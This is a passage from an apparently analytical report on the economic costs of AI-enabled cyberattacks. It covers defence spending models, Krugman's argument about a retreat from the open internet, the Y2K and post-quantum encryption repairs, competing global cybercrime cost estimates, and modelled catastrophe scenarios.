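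The missing payments could also become real losses. Eisenbach and colleagues calculate that if the attacked bank's payments never arrived, an impaired bank at the 95th percentile would lose as much as 37% of its core capital. If it could not raise new capital, it would have to shrink by more than a third to restore its capital ratio. A loss that large could reduce lending, unlike a short outage.

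According to Martin, Britain's 2026 *National Risk Register* describes a severe scenario in which attackers overwrite hard drives at important financial institutions, restoring the systems takes years, and people withdraw their money because they no longer trust their balances. Bailey wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

An attacker would find it hard to corrupt the records of a whole financial system. The sending bank, the receiving bank and the payment system between them each record a payment, so a false entry in one place conflicts with the others. Criminals who want money also gain little from random damage. A hostile state might have more reason to try, and AI could reduce the skilled work needed to make false entries look consistent.

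The cost would depend on whether auditors could put an upper limit on the possible error. Suppose a bank has two million accounts averaging $10,000 each, or $20 billion in total. If auditors can show that at most one account in a thousand is wrong, and that no error is larger than the average balance, a government could guarantee every balance for at most $20 million and let the bank reopen. If they cannot set a limit, the guarantee might cost billions, and the $20 billion could stay frozen while they check.

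## The cost of defence and of using less technology

A bank that never suffers a serious cyberattack still pays people to prevent one. Threats also lead companies to close a service until it is safe, turn down a technology they would otherwise have used, or stop other work to install a patch. Every company at risk bears these costs, but only some become victims, so the total can exceed the damage from successful attacks.

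### How the costs show up in GDP and productivity

Economists commonly measure productivity as either output per hour of work (labour productivity) or output from a given amount of labour and capital (total factor productivity, or TFP).

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each add £100,000 of value a year. If a threat leads it to move two of them from production to security, its output falls from £10 million to £9.8 million, which lowers GDP, and its labour productivity falls by 2%. If it hires two unemployed people for security instead, its output stays at £10 million and GDP does not fall, but its productivity still falls by about 2% because it now has 102 workers.

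| Cost | GDP | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff move from production to security | Falls by what they used to produce | Falls |
| Firm buys security software for several years' use | Rises if suppliers have spare capacity, because the purchase counts as investment | TFP falls later, because the firm has more capital but no more output |
| Staff install emergency patches in overtime | Hardly changes | Falls if employers record the extra hours |
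| Firm withdraws a paid service as a precaution | Falls by the value added that nobody makes up | Falls while staff wait |
| Government withdraws a website | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Firm does not adopt a useful technology | Stays below what it could have been | Grows more slowly |

Closing government websites hardly affects measured GDP because statisticians value most public services by what they cost to provide. If a ministry closes its website for a day but pays its staff as usual, its measured output stays the same.

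Some patching is missing from the official figures for a similar reason. Statisticians usually use programmers' pay to estimate the value of software that a firm writes for itself. If the programmers spend a month repairing old code, statisticians may still count part of that month's pay as new software.

Patching takes a lot of staff time. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) counts 1,252 flaws in Microsoft's November update, while Goldstein's figure is nearly 1,100. For each one, security teams had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that the fix would break other software. If 10,000 large organisations spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,252 flaws, the work would take about 3.1 million hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $313 million. A year of such updates from this one supplier would cost nearly $4 billion, which is only about 0.01% of American GDP.

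Precautionary closures have also cost little so far. *The internet breaks* (Smith, 2026) reports that during the October emergency over flaws in PHP, the National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations to take systems offline if they could not update them at once. Mowshowitz lists a game publisher, a bookmarking service and a free wiki that explains web comics among the sites that closed. Someone who could not buy a game that Wednesday could buy it on Thursday, and closing the wiki would barely affect GDP, even if its readers missed it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*, warn that such weeks may become normal. An online shop that had to close one day a month would lose about 3% of its selling time, though probably a much smaller share of its sales.

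The largest visible cost of defence is ordinary security spending. In 2025 the research company Gartner forecast that organisations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on security products and services in 2026, 12.5% more than the year before. That is about 0.2% of world output. The figure leaves out much of the pay of organisations' own security staff, but it includes much protection that they would have bought without AI.

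Like any yearly loss, security spending slows growth only if its share of output keeps rising. At the forecast pace, that share rises by little more than 0.01 percentage points a year, which would slow growth by about the same amount.

### How much a firm should spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting researchers at the University of Maryland, published the standard model of this choice in 2002. In their model, a firm should keep spending on security until the last pound it spends prevents just one pound of expected loss. One version of the model can be written as

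total cost = *z* + *L* × 0.5^(*z*/*h*)

Here *z* is what the firm spends, *L* is its expected loss if it spends nothing, and *h* is the amount of spending that halves the remaining risk. Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost £10 million, so *L* is £1 million, and suppose *h* is £250,000.

| Security spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
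| £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £250,000 | £500,000 | £750,000 |
| £368,000 | £361,000 | £729,000 |
| £500,000 | £250,000 | £750,000 |
| £1,000,000 | £62,500 | £1,062,500 |

The firm does best by spending £368,000, about 37% of its expected loss. It should accept the remaining risk, because removing more of it would cost more than it saves.

The best amount to spend never exceeds that share, whatever protection costs. If halving the risk cost £100,000, the firm would need to spend only £279,000, because protection would be cheap. If it cost £500,000, protection would be poor value and the firm should spend £236,000. At £700,000, the firm should spend nothing. The highest possible share is 1/*e*, or 36.8%, where *e* is about 2.718.

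The 37% is an upper limit on security spending, and the best amount may be lower. It is a share of the expected loss, not of the value of the data or machines at risk. The limit also assumes that the first pounds spent do the most good. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, both of which have this property. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson constructed a case that met their general conditions but called for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser conditions, he got close to 100%.

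The ceiling can fail when a defence is all-or-nothing. If spending £600,000 removes the whole £1 million risk but spending £500,000 achieves nothing, the firm should spend £600,000. AI may make such cases more common, because an attacker who uses it to try every entry point will find the one left unsecured. Securing nine out of ten may therefore bring little benefit.

The model also implies that reported losses can stay stable while the burden from AI grows, so anyone who uses them to track the threat could miss the increase. Suppose AI doubles the loss the firm would expect without protection to £2 million. The firm should then spend another £250,000 a year on protection, which halves the risk again and brings the remaining loss back to £361,000. Its losses are the same as before, but it is £250,000 a year worse off.

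### Why firms spend too little

A firm that considers only its own losses will usually spend less on security than is best for the economy. Suppose a break-in at the firm in the example would cost its customers and suppliers as much as it costs the firm, making the combined expected loss £2 million. Spending £618,000 would be best for everyone together, but the firm chooses £368,000. It doesn't spend the extra £250,000 because that would save it only £180,000, even though its customers and suppliers would save another £180,000.

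Important suppliers may underspend on defence by much more. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost the victims' customers four times what it cost the victims, though the estimate was very uncertain. At that ratio, spending about £950,000 would be best overall, more than two and a half times what the firm would choose.

If a company's visible defences merely divert a criminal to another company, the first gains at the second's expense, and companies may buy too much protection of this kind. Fixing a flaw in shared software does not have this problem, because it protects everyone who uses the software.

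Small firms have another reason to underspend, because many security costs are about the same for ten employees as for a thousand. Nordqvist (2026), in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that 26.7% of large firms used AI for security in 2025, compared with 9.6% of medium-sized firms and 3.7% of small ones. These figures measure how many firms use AI for security, not how well protected they are, and a small firm may get AI-based protection from a supplier without knowing it.

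The obvious remedy is to buy security from a specialist. *The End of the Internet* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the company that hosts Thompson's site patched it before the PHP flaws became public. He thinks it would now be crazy to run such a site by hand, as he did in 2003. A host can spread the cost of a good security team over thousands of customers, but if the host fails, they all go offline together.

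### Krugman's argument that AI hacking will make people poorer

Using the internet less could cost far more than buying more security. The economist Krugman argues in *Hack Apocalypse Now* (28 October 2026) that AI hacking may make people poorer for several years by causing them to use the internet less.

Krugman's starting point is that the world's software is complex, often old and full of flaws that AI can find cheaply. He adds that patches reveal flaws to attackers and that users can strip the safety training from models they download. The evidence for all this is strong, but finding a flaw doesn't always enable an attacker to do damage with it. Hunt (2026), a security researcher, pointed out in *Weekly Update 527*, a day before Krugman's essay, that the predicted collapse of the internet had not happened. Hunt doubts that precautions alone explain this. Attackers could have taken over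 a huge number of neglected sites if the PHP flaws had been easy to exploit.

Krugman expects the threat to push people towards restricted networks. He takes the idea from the technology writer Azhar, who predicts in *The internet's Wuhan moment* (2026) that the internet will become safer but less open. Krugman compares these networks to the gated community where his parents lived, which visitors could enter only if a resident had given their names to the gate staff. His examples are early AOL and SABRE, the system travel agents used to book flights. He does not expect people to return to filing cabinets, or even to rely mainly on networks with no internet connection.

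This step is the weakest in the argument, because there are milder ways to adapt. If Thompson is right, amateurs will stop running their own servers. Site owners would lose some independence, but anyone could still visit a site or buy from it, so customers would notice little change. Azhar also sees some room for adaptation. In *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues* (2026), a conversation that Krugman published three days after the essay, he compares the internet to a crowded bazaar and says its lack of a fixed design has helped it respond to problems and stay fairly resilient.

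Krugman then estimates that the open internet raised GDP by around 10%, but he does not show the calculation. American labour productivity provides a rough check. It grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, which left it about 14% higher than it would have been on the old trend. If the open internet added 10% in that period, it accounted for roughly 70% of this gain, leaving little for faster chips, better software and everything else. But some of the open internet's benefits came later, with cloud computing and smartphones. The estimate is possible but looks high, especially as closed networks could have delivered some of the same gains.

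Krugman expects a more secure system to lose only part of the 10% gain in the long run. If it lost a quarter, GDP would end up about 2.3% lower. A crude calculation based on the time lost to extra security checks gives a smaller figure. If the checks took five minutes of every eight-hour working day, they would use up about 1% of working time. Both losses would lower the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate.

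His greater worry is the transition, since the economy has reorganised itself around the open web. If people again had to visit a travel agent to buy a plane ticket, they would find that most of the agents had gone. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it fits the evidence from supply chains that losses are much larger before people have had time to find substitutes. But the travel agent is an extreme case. An airline could instead require stronger identification on its website, which would annoy customers but wouldn't require new offices.

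If the retreat from technology cost anything at all, people would be poorer than they might have been. The losses would have to be much larger to make them poorer than they are today. If output would otherwise grow 2% a year, the retreat would have to wipe out about a fifth of the internet's 10% gain to prevent any growth in the first year, and nearly two thirds to leave output no higher after three years.

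In December 2026, by contrast, the OECD raised its estimate of world growth that year from 2.9% to 3.2% and predicted 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Forecasters often miss recessions, so this does not refute Krugman. But his essay describes the damage as already happening, and five weeks later the OECD still expected faster growth.

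### The year-2000 repairs

The world has carried out one enormous software repair before. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. From the mid-1990s, programmers found and corrected the dates in old code and tested the results, while companies replaced equipment they could not repair.

Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of fixing the Y2K bug at $300 billion to $600 billion, or roughly $600 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money (Daly 2026, *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K*). This was about 1% to 2% of one year's world output at the time, though the spending was spread over several years. The US Department of Commerce put the American cost at about $100 billion, around 1% of a year's GDP.

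The effect on productivity was small. Edward Kelley, a governor of the Federal Reserve, estimated in 1998 that the work might reduce American labour productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, and GDP growth by less. This is plausible, because $100 billion over five years is about 0.2% of GDP a year. Productivity was growing faster in those years than it had in decades, so nobody could have spotted the drag in the published figures. Some of the money bought newer computers that companies would have needed soon anyway, and buying them early may have deepened the slump in technology investment that followed.

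Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin argue that if the danger had been great, countries and small businesses that did little to prepare should have suffered, but they had few serious problems.

Defenders of the programme reply that nothing went wrong because programmers had fixed the worst errors. Those who had not prepared also benefited from other people's work, since a software company that corrected its product for American customers could ship the same version to Italy. Some errors still caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome test results.

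Both sides are probably partly right. Repairs to widely used programs and critical systems protected many people, but many companies also paid consultants to check machines they could safely have fixed after a failure. The quiet New Year is poor evidence against the whole programme, because a precaution can be worth its cost even if the danger never arrives. For example, the $100 billion would have been a fair price for cutting the chance of a $1 trillion loss by ten percentage points.

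People now disagree about the PHP flaws in much the same way. Mowshowitz compares them to the year-2000 problem and thinks things could have gone very badly without the repairs. Hunt's neglected websites are the equivalent of the unprepared countries. They weaken the claim that patching saved the internet, but less than they seem to, because large networks were also blocking attacks on sites whose owners had done nothing.

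### Replacing the world's encryption

A repair programme of similar scope may now be starting. Most secure connections rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, methods that let computers exchange secrets and prove their identity. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the American standards agency NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist such an attack.

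On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call for a faster move.

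In the same week, Anthropic published AI-assisted research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards meant to replace current encryption. The attack would need quantum computers far beyond today's, and a group of cryptographers who reviewed it recommended continuing with the switch to these standards. But Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Companies may therefore have to replace their encryption twice, so it makes sense to build systems that let them easily swap one method for another.

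The work resembles the year-2000 repairs. Organisations have to find every place where they use encryption, update that encryption, and isolate equipment that cannot be updated. A cloud company can do much of this centrally for its customers, but an electricity company may have to replace old devices one by one. The federal government has moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030, which means retiring some equipment up to five years early. Mark Horvath of Gartner told Daly that only about 15% of the companies Gartner works with have acknowledged the threat, set money aside and begun the work.

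Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the total cost of moving to quantum-resistant encryption. In 2024 the White House expected civilian agencies to spend about $7.1 billion on it by 2035. The federal government's year-2000 repairs cost about $8.5 billion, or around $17 billion in today's money. Scaling down the worldwide cost of year-2000 repairs by the same proportion gives about $250 billion to $460 billion, less than half a percent of one year's world output. The actual cost could be much higher, because the 2024 estimate left out national security systems and assumed a slower timetable.

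The year-2000 problem had a fixed deadline, and a program that failed would usually have failed visibly. Upgrading encryption has no such deadline. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a company that delays may lose its secrets without noticing. Managers are therefore strongly tempted to wait, even though waiting and then rushing would probably cost more.

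### AI that companies do not use

Security worries may also keep companies from using AI itself. 金融界's *经合组织警告，AI驱动的攻击关键基础设施单起事件或致数百亿经济损失* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a Chinese financial site, reports that the OECD said in its December 2026 outlook that growing cyber threats could slow the development and adoption of AI and hold down earnings growth. Such a summary is weak evidence of what the OECD wrote, but the mechanism is plausible.

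The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua. If the gain were 0.4 points and security worries cut it by a quarter, growth would be 0.1 points a year slower, and after ten years output would be about 1% lower than without those worries. That is several times what the world now spends on security products and services, and the loss would keep growing for as long as the worries lasted. If the worries only delayed the whole gain by one year, output would be about 0.4% lower until companies caught up.

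No one has measured how much security worries hold back AI adoption. Xinhua reports that fewer than 10% of individuals use AI intensively at work every day and that most firms using it have not reorganised their work around it. Habit, cost and lack of skill could explain much of that. The threat of cyberattacks also encourages some firms to adopt AI. The share of firms using AI for security rose by 23% in 2025, though only to 5.3%.

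Some of the caution is sensible because AI agents can use the passwords and tools that companies give them in ways that are hard to predict or monitor, according to OECD analysis reported in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026). If a company lets an agent read its customer database but not delete anything, it loses a little convenience and avoids a potentially ruinous mistake. Banning AI altogether sacrifices much more, and the loss won't appear in the company's accounts or in GDP figures.

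## Estimates of the yearly cost and of the worst cases

Published estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest would be about a fifth of world output. The estimates differ mostly because people count different things and extrapolate differently. Estimates of single catastrophes are harder to check, because they describe events larger than any on record.

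### About $500 billion a year

Probably the most careful recent estimate of the global cost of cybercrime is about $500 billion a year. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their total includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, another $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. Their 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

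The central estimate is 0.45% of 2024 world GDP, which was about $111 trillion, and the interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 0.9%. The total includes online fraud as well as hacking. It leaves out accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage and, in principle, business interruption, stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms.

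| Step | Figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that noticed a breach or attack within a year | 43% | |
| Share of those firms that suffered harm | 16% | 6.9% of all firms |
| Average cost of a harmed firm's worst incident | £8,260 | $726 per firm surveyed |
| Allowance for the year's other incidents | × 3 | $2,180 per firm |
| British firms with employees | × 1.4 million | $3.0 billion |
| Allowance for the public sector | × 1.8 | $5.5 billion |
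| From Britain to the world, in proportion to GDP | × 32 | $176 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is their own judgement, and the total depends heavily on it. Firms that noticed any attacks noticed about 20 a year on average. The world total would be $59 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much as the worst.

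The allowance for the public sector looks too large. It is based on British government spending, which equals 44% of GDP, but much of that goes to pensions and benefits, which households then spend. Public bodies produce only about a fifth of British output. A factor of 1.25 would fit that share better and would lower the world total to about $120 billion.

On the other hand, the survey probably misses the largest losses. It collected costs from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, and a few British companies have over 100,000 employees. The calculation implies a yearly British total of about £4.3 billion. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, or 44% of that total, although much of this loss came from the kind of interruption that the GovAI estimate is meant to exclude.

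To estimate losses to individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues use a 2020 survey in which about 10,000 American adults reported losing an average of $49 to six kinds of cybercrime. They adjust this average for inflation and divide it by 30%, the share of cybercrimes against individuals that belonged to these six kinds. They then multiply by 267 million American adults and scale up to the world, which gives a little over $200 billion.

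By 2024 the six kinds made up only 14% of such crimes, because investment and cryptocurrency fraud had grown. Lukosiute and colleagues list the 14% among their inputs but use the 30% in their calculation. Using 14% instead would give about $440 billion for individuals and about $740 billion overall, which is still within their interval.

The defence figure is the roughest. Three market research firms put security spending in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take about $200 billion as the midpoint and assume that half of it pays for cleaning up after incidents, a cost the business figure already includes.

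Of the $500 billion, cleaning up costs businesses about $125 billion, and defence costs $100 billion. Together they use up labour and equipment worth about 0.2% of world output. Most of the remaining $275 billion is money that criminals took from their victims, which is a transfer rather than a loss to the world economy.

### Where the trillions come from

The best-known figure is more than 20 times as large. In 2020 the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, about 9% of world output. It took an earlier figure of $6 trillion for 2021 and added 15% a year for four years. The security company eSentire publicised the corresponding figure for 2024, $9.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues list that figure among the estimates with no published method.

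This is implausible when compared with the British survey. A cost of 9% of GDP would come to about £270 billion a year in Britain. Even if only half of that fell on firms with employees, each would lose about £95,000 a year on average. In the survey, a firm's worst incident cost under £600 on average, counting the firms that suffered no harm. Both figures could be right only if the survey missed nearly all of the losses.

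RAND published three models in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that these models estimate how much attackers could destroy but don't account for how likely the attacks are. The first relies on data from about 50 Dutch companies. The second treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third assumes that whole industries lose the same share of revenue as the victims in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe. RAND was exploring possible exposure, so people are wrong to quote its results as actual yearly losses.

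Crime reports understate losses because most victims never file one. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. Assuming other countries' losses are proportional to their GDP, the world total is about $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses and $70 billion if they report 90%. The true share is hard to know, because people who lose $50,000 are presumably more likely to report it than people who lose $50.

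The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2018 that malicious cyber activity had cost the American economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. The estimate relied heavily on how far share prices fell after companies disclosed attacks. That method captures losses from stolen trade secrets, which surveys mostly miss, but it also counts business that moved to a competitor as a loss to the economy.

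| Estimate | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| White House, United States only (2016) | $57–109 billion | 0.3–0.6% of American GDP |
| FBI reports scaled up to the world (2024) | $70–630 billion | 0.1–0.6% |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, world | $100 billion–$1 trillion | 0.1–0.9% |
| RAND's three models, world | $0.8–22.5 trillion | about 1–22% |
| Cybersecurity Ventures, world (2025) | $10.5 trillion | about 9% |

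The estimates in the first three rows are all roughly a few tenths of a percent of GDP. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they count different things. The White House included lost trade secrets and largely ignored fraud against individuals, while the FBI figure is mostly fraud.

### One false answer can add billions

Surveys avoid the problem of unreported crime, but Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that a handful of unverified answers often determines the result. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the average rises by $50 per person. Across 200 million adults, that single answer adds $10 billion to the estimated total loss.

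Errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because someone can exaggerate a loss by $50,000 but nobody can report a loss below zero to balance it. In an opinion poll, by contrast, each person's answer counts equally.

The survey behind the GovAI figure is ten times as large, so a single false answer distorts it less. One false claim of $50,000 would still raise its average from $49 to $54 and, once scaled up, add about $21 billion to the world total.

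Cost estimates depend on definitions as much as on sampling. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Ross Anderson and colleagues (2012), separates what criminals take from what victims lose indirectly and what everyone spends on defence. In one example, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. Including defence could therefore make an estimate of the cost of spam several hundred times larger. Anderson and colleagues declined to add up their figures because they expected people to quote the total without its caveats.

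Adding categories also counts some money twice. If a bank refunds a customer who lost $1,000 to fraud, a survey of individuals and a survey of banks may each record the $1,000 loss. Reported losses can also include money that is later recovered. The FBI has frozen or recovered about 70% of the funds in certain cases of business email fraud, but a victim who filed a report on the first day would have listed the full amount.

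All this makes it very hard to tell how much AI is adding to the cost. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would cost about $100 billion a year, which some AI companies have used as a threshold for catastrophic harm. But nobody could detect a 20% rise in the total, because its plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people scam operations hire, since a fall in hiring could mean that AI was doing the work instead.

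### Why past averages mislead

Yearly totals mostly reflect frequent, fairly small losses. If losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events cause much of the damage, even ten years of totals may not include the most costly event.

Suppose large cyber incidents cost the world $10 billion in an ordinary year, and each year there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The true average is $20 billion a year, but even 20 years of perfect data would almost never produce that figure. There is an 82% chance that no catastrophe occurs in those 20 years, in which case the recorded average is $10 billion a year. If exactly one occurs, the recorded average is $60 billion a year.

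A power law is a common way to describe a heavy tail. Suppose one incident a year costs at least $1 billion. The chance that such an incident costs at least *x* billion dollars is then

chance = (1/*x*)^*a*

where a smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail.

| Exponent *a* | $10 billion or more | $100 billion or more | $1 trillion or more | Average cost of incidents above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
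| 1 | once in 10 years | once in 100 years | once in 1,000 years | no finite average |
| 1.5 | once in 32 years | once in 1,000 years | once in 32,000 years | $3 billion |
| 2 | once in 100 years | once in 10,000 years | once in a million years | $2 billion |

If the exponent is 1, the average loss keeps rising as the record gets longer, because larger incidents keep occurring, though in practice the size of the economy sets a limit. A 25-year record with one or two incidents above $10 billion fits either of the first two rows fairly well, but those rows differ by a factor of 10 in the likelihood of a $100 billion incident and by a factor of 32 in that of a $1 trillion incident.

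Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail is. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found in 2010 that the number of personal records stolen in a breach followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, which means an extremely heavy tail. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest later fitted a distribution with a thinner tail to American breaches and found no upward trend in their size or frequency over a decade. Both studies counted stolen records, and the cost of a breach probably rises more slowly than that count.

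Banks and insurers have used such methods for decades. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) contrasts this with research on AI risk, which often examines a single model or dataset and ignores how failures in connected systems might coincide.

### The record since 1998

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, counts about 20 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with a combined cost of roughly $310 billion after adjusting for inflation. That is about $12 billion a year, or 2% to 3% of the $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for cybercrime and defence. So far, ordinary fraud and hacking have cost far more than these catastrophes.

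Even this record is uncertain. Its largest entry is MyDoom, a 2004 email worm whose losses Johansmeyer estimates at about $66 billion in today's money. The usual figure at the time, $38 billion, came from mi2g, a London security firm whose loss estimates were heavily criticized. If MyDoom cost a tenth of Johansmeyer's estimate, the total losses in the record would be about a fifth lower.

Estimates for better-studied attacks also vary. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* puts the cost of two 2017 attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Lukosiute and colleagues, also writing for GovAI, cite $10 billion as a high estimate for WannaCry.

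The 3L3C blog post *Cyber Risk Reality Check for Defense AI Teams* gives a combined cost of $8 billion to $10 billion for four of the best-known incidents of 2023 and 2024, including the CrowdStrike outage and the attack on Change Healthcare. That is probably too low, because estimated losses for CrowdStrike's largest American customers and Change Healthcare's owner total $8.5 billion, without counting other victims or the other two incidents.

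Johansmeyer thinks cyber catastrophes have stayed fairly small because people can reverse most digital damage. After an attack on a factory, for example, technicians can reinstall the software, and the building is still intact. GovAI, in its study of worms, gives more weight to luck. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. GovAI estimates that with modest changes to the code, either attack could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

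Both explanations are probably partly right, and the record is too short to show how much luck mattered. If a trillion-dollar incident had a 1-in-30 chance of happening each year, there would still be a 40% chance of seeing none in 27 years. Going 27 years without one rules out only yearly chances above about 10%, with 95% confidence.

### Modelled catastrophes

Insurers and economists build scenarios in which they choose an event, assume how many systems it stops and for how long, and use an economic model to calculate the loss. The event and its size are assumptions, so a precise result can still be far from the truth.

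The best-known scenario comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which estimated in 2023 that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. That is about 0.6% of world output over five years, which is close to $600 trillion. If the whole loss fell in the first year, it would lower that year's output by about 3%.

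The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The worst version can have at most 9% of the weight, because the average is so close to the bottom of the range. Even the mildest version would cost seven times as much as all the catastrophes in Johansmeyer's history combined. A loss that large may be possible, but the estimate depends on a model of how payments support trade, and no past event is close enough in size to test that model.

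The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which worked on the payments scenario with Lloyd's, had already modelled an attack through shared software in its *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (2014). In the scenario, a fictional supplier of database software distributes sabotaged code that slowly corrupts its customers' data. The researchers used the real customers of Oracle, a large database company, to illustrate how many of the world's biggest firms depend on the same supplier. They estimated the loss at $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion over five years, or very roughly 1% to 4% of world output in that period. The losses are so large because the companies make decisions based on false data for months before they notice, and their backups contain the same errors.

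In 2015, Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers also modelled a blackout in which malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. Most get it back within days, but some wait for weeks. The American economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attacker would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is $1,000 per person, a little over half of what Americans produce per person in a week. This seems reasonable if some work continues and some happens later. GovAI calculates that the disruption would be about 10,000 times greater than in any cyberattack on a power grid so far. Hackers who attacked the Ukrainian grid in 2015, for example, cut off about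 230,000 customers for a few hours.

A global internet outage could happen without a criminal attack. Allianz Commercial (2026), part of the German insurer Allianz, lists technical failures and solar storms among the possible causes. It cites a 2025 Lloyd's estimate that a solar storm could cost the world economy $2.4 trillion over five years.

Few economists have modelled AI-driven attacks in particular. Rehab Osman and colleagues did so in 2024 in the journal *Risk Analysis*, using a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the world economy as industries and countries that trade with each other and calculates how prices and quantities change after a shock. The Society for Risk Analysis' summary, *Study Shows AI-Driven Cyberattacks Can Inflict Damage on GDP and Supply Chains*, reports that GDP falls by between 0.02% and 0.25% in the low-threat case, with somewhat larger losses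 in China, Japan and South Korea.

In the high-threat case, China's exports to the United States fall by 24%, while its exports to Britain and the European Union fall by only 4.5% and 3.2%. Some of the trade moves through countries such as India and Japan, which gain business as intermediaries. The summary calls the fall in GDP more pronounced but gives no figure.

Models of this kind usually assume that buyers can switch suppliers fairly smoothly. That assumption is reasonable for a threat that lasts for years, but it can greatly understate the harm from a sudden outage. The results also depend on how much damage the researchers assumed an attack would do to each industry. Mentioning AI adds little by itself, since the same assumed damage would presumably produce the same losses whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

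The OECD's December 2026 outlook contains the newest scenarios. According to 冯, they cover serious AI failures in the United States, from a breakdown of AI built into commercial software to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. A single event would cost $11 billion to $85 billion, or 0.03% to 0.27% of American GDP, which is about $32 trillion in 2026 (Conversable Economist, *AI and Future Growth*, 2026).

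The OECD treats the indirect effects as much less certain. It leaves open whether AI incidents would cause depositors to withdraw money and banks to lend less. If they did, the total could be well above $85 billion.

冯 also reports a scenario from Bloomberg's economists in which the AI boom collapses without a cyber incident. American share prices fall by 20%, lenders demand higher interest rates from risky borrowers, and companies stop investing in data centres for a while. World GDP falls by 1.3%, or about $1.6 trillion, in the first year. That is nearly 20 times the top of the OECD's range, so on these figures a collapse of the AI boom would damage the world economy more than one AI incident would.

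| Scenario | Where and over what period | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a payments system (Lloyd's, 2023) | World, five years | $3.5 trillion on average | Weights for the three versions |
| Solar storm (Lloyd's, 2025) | World, five years | $2.4 trillion | Not in the headline figure |
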